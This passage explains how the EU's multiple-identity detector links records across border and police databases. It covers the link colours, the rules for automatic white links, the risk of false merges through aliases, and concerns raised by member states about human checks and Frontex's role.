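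Suppose the engineer's visa file and the broker's police alert gave the same name, date of birth, sex and nationality, but different fingerprints. The detector would create a yellow link. An official would compare the records, conclude that they describe two men, and turn the link green. Later searches that matched both records would show that the records belong to different people. A language model that received the link's colour could report this too.

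The rules for automatic white links are much stricter than the threshold that merged the Melniks. The records must have the same or similar identity data and the same biometric data, such as fingerprints. If one database has no biometric data on the person, a shared travel document can replace the biometric match.

These rules could still produce a false merge. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/332* (2023) includes aliases in the comparison of identity data. For police alerts, aliases include the details of a real person whose identity a wanted person has misused. If the broker had used the engineer's name and passport, and one database had no fingerprints, the detector could link the engineer to the broker's alert without a human check. This is an inference from the 2023 wording, which the European Commission has since amended, and other safeguards may prevent such a link.

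The engineer might not find out about the link, because the chapter requires officials to tell people about white links that follow a manual check, subject to security exceptions, but not about automatic ones. If an authority has evidence that a link is wrong, it must check the data and, if necessary, correct or erase the link without delay. But the system deletes its log of which details it treated as the same or similar within a year, so a later investigator would have to work out the reason for the link from the source records.

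A wrong link can also spread, because the detector extends existing links to new data that matches the linked records. Officials must assess each yellow link separately but also take existing links into account, so an earlier mistake could influence a later decision. Under the law, however, a red link alone cannot justify any legal consequence for the person.

Human checks may come too late, or there may be too many of them. In comments in the Council of the EU's *Non-paper on the Implementation of Interoperability* (2025), Norway and Sweden worried that the detector would start only after a border officer had decided whether to admit the traveller. Sweden argued that the law already allows officers to register the data earlier, which would solve the problem. Romania noted that nobody could yet estimate how many yellow links border checks would produce.

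A unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, will resolve yellow links for the first year. Governments have discussed keeping it involved afterwards, but Sweden objected that, unlike a border guard, staff in a distant office could not ask the traveller follow-up questions.

The European Commission wrote its definition of similar identity data partly to limit the number of yellow links, because each one takes up officials' time and burdens the person concerned. A broader definition would reduce that work, but it would also let more pairs with matching passports become white links without a human check.
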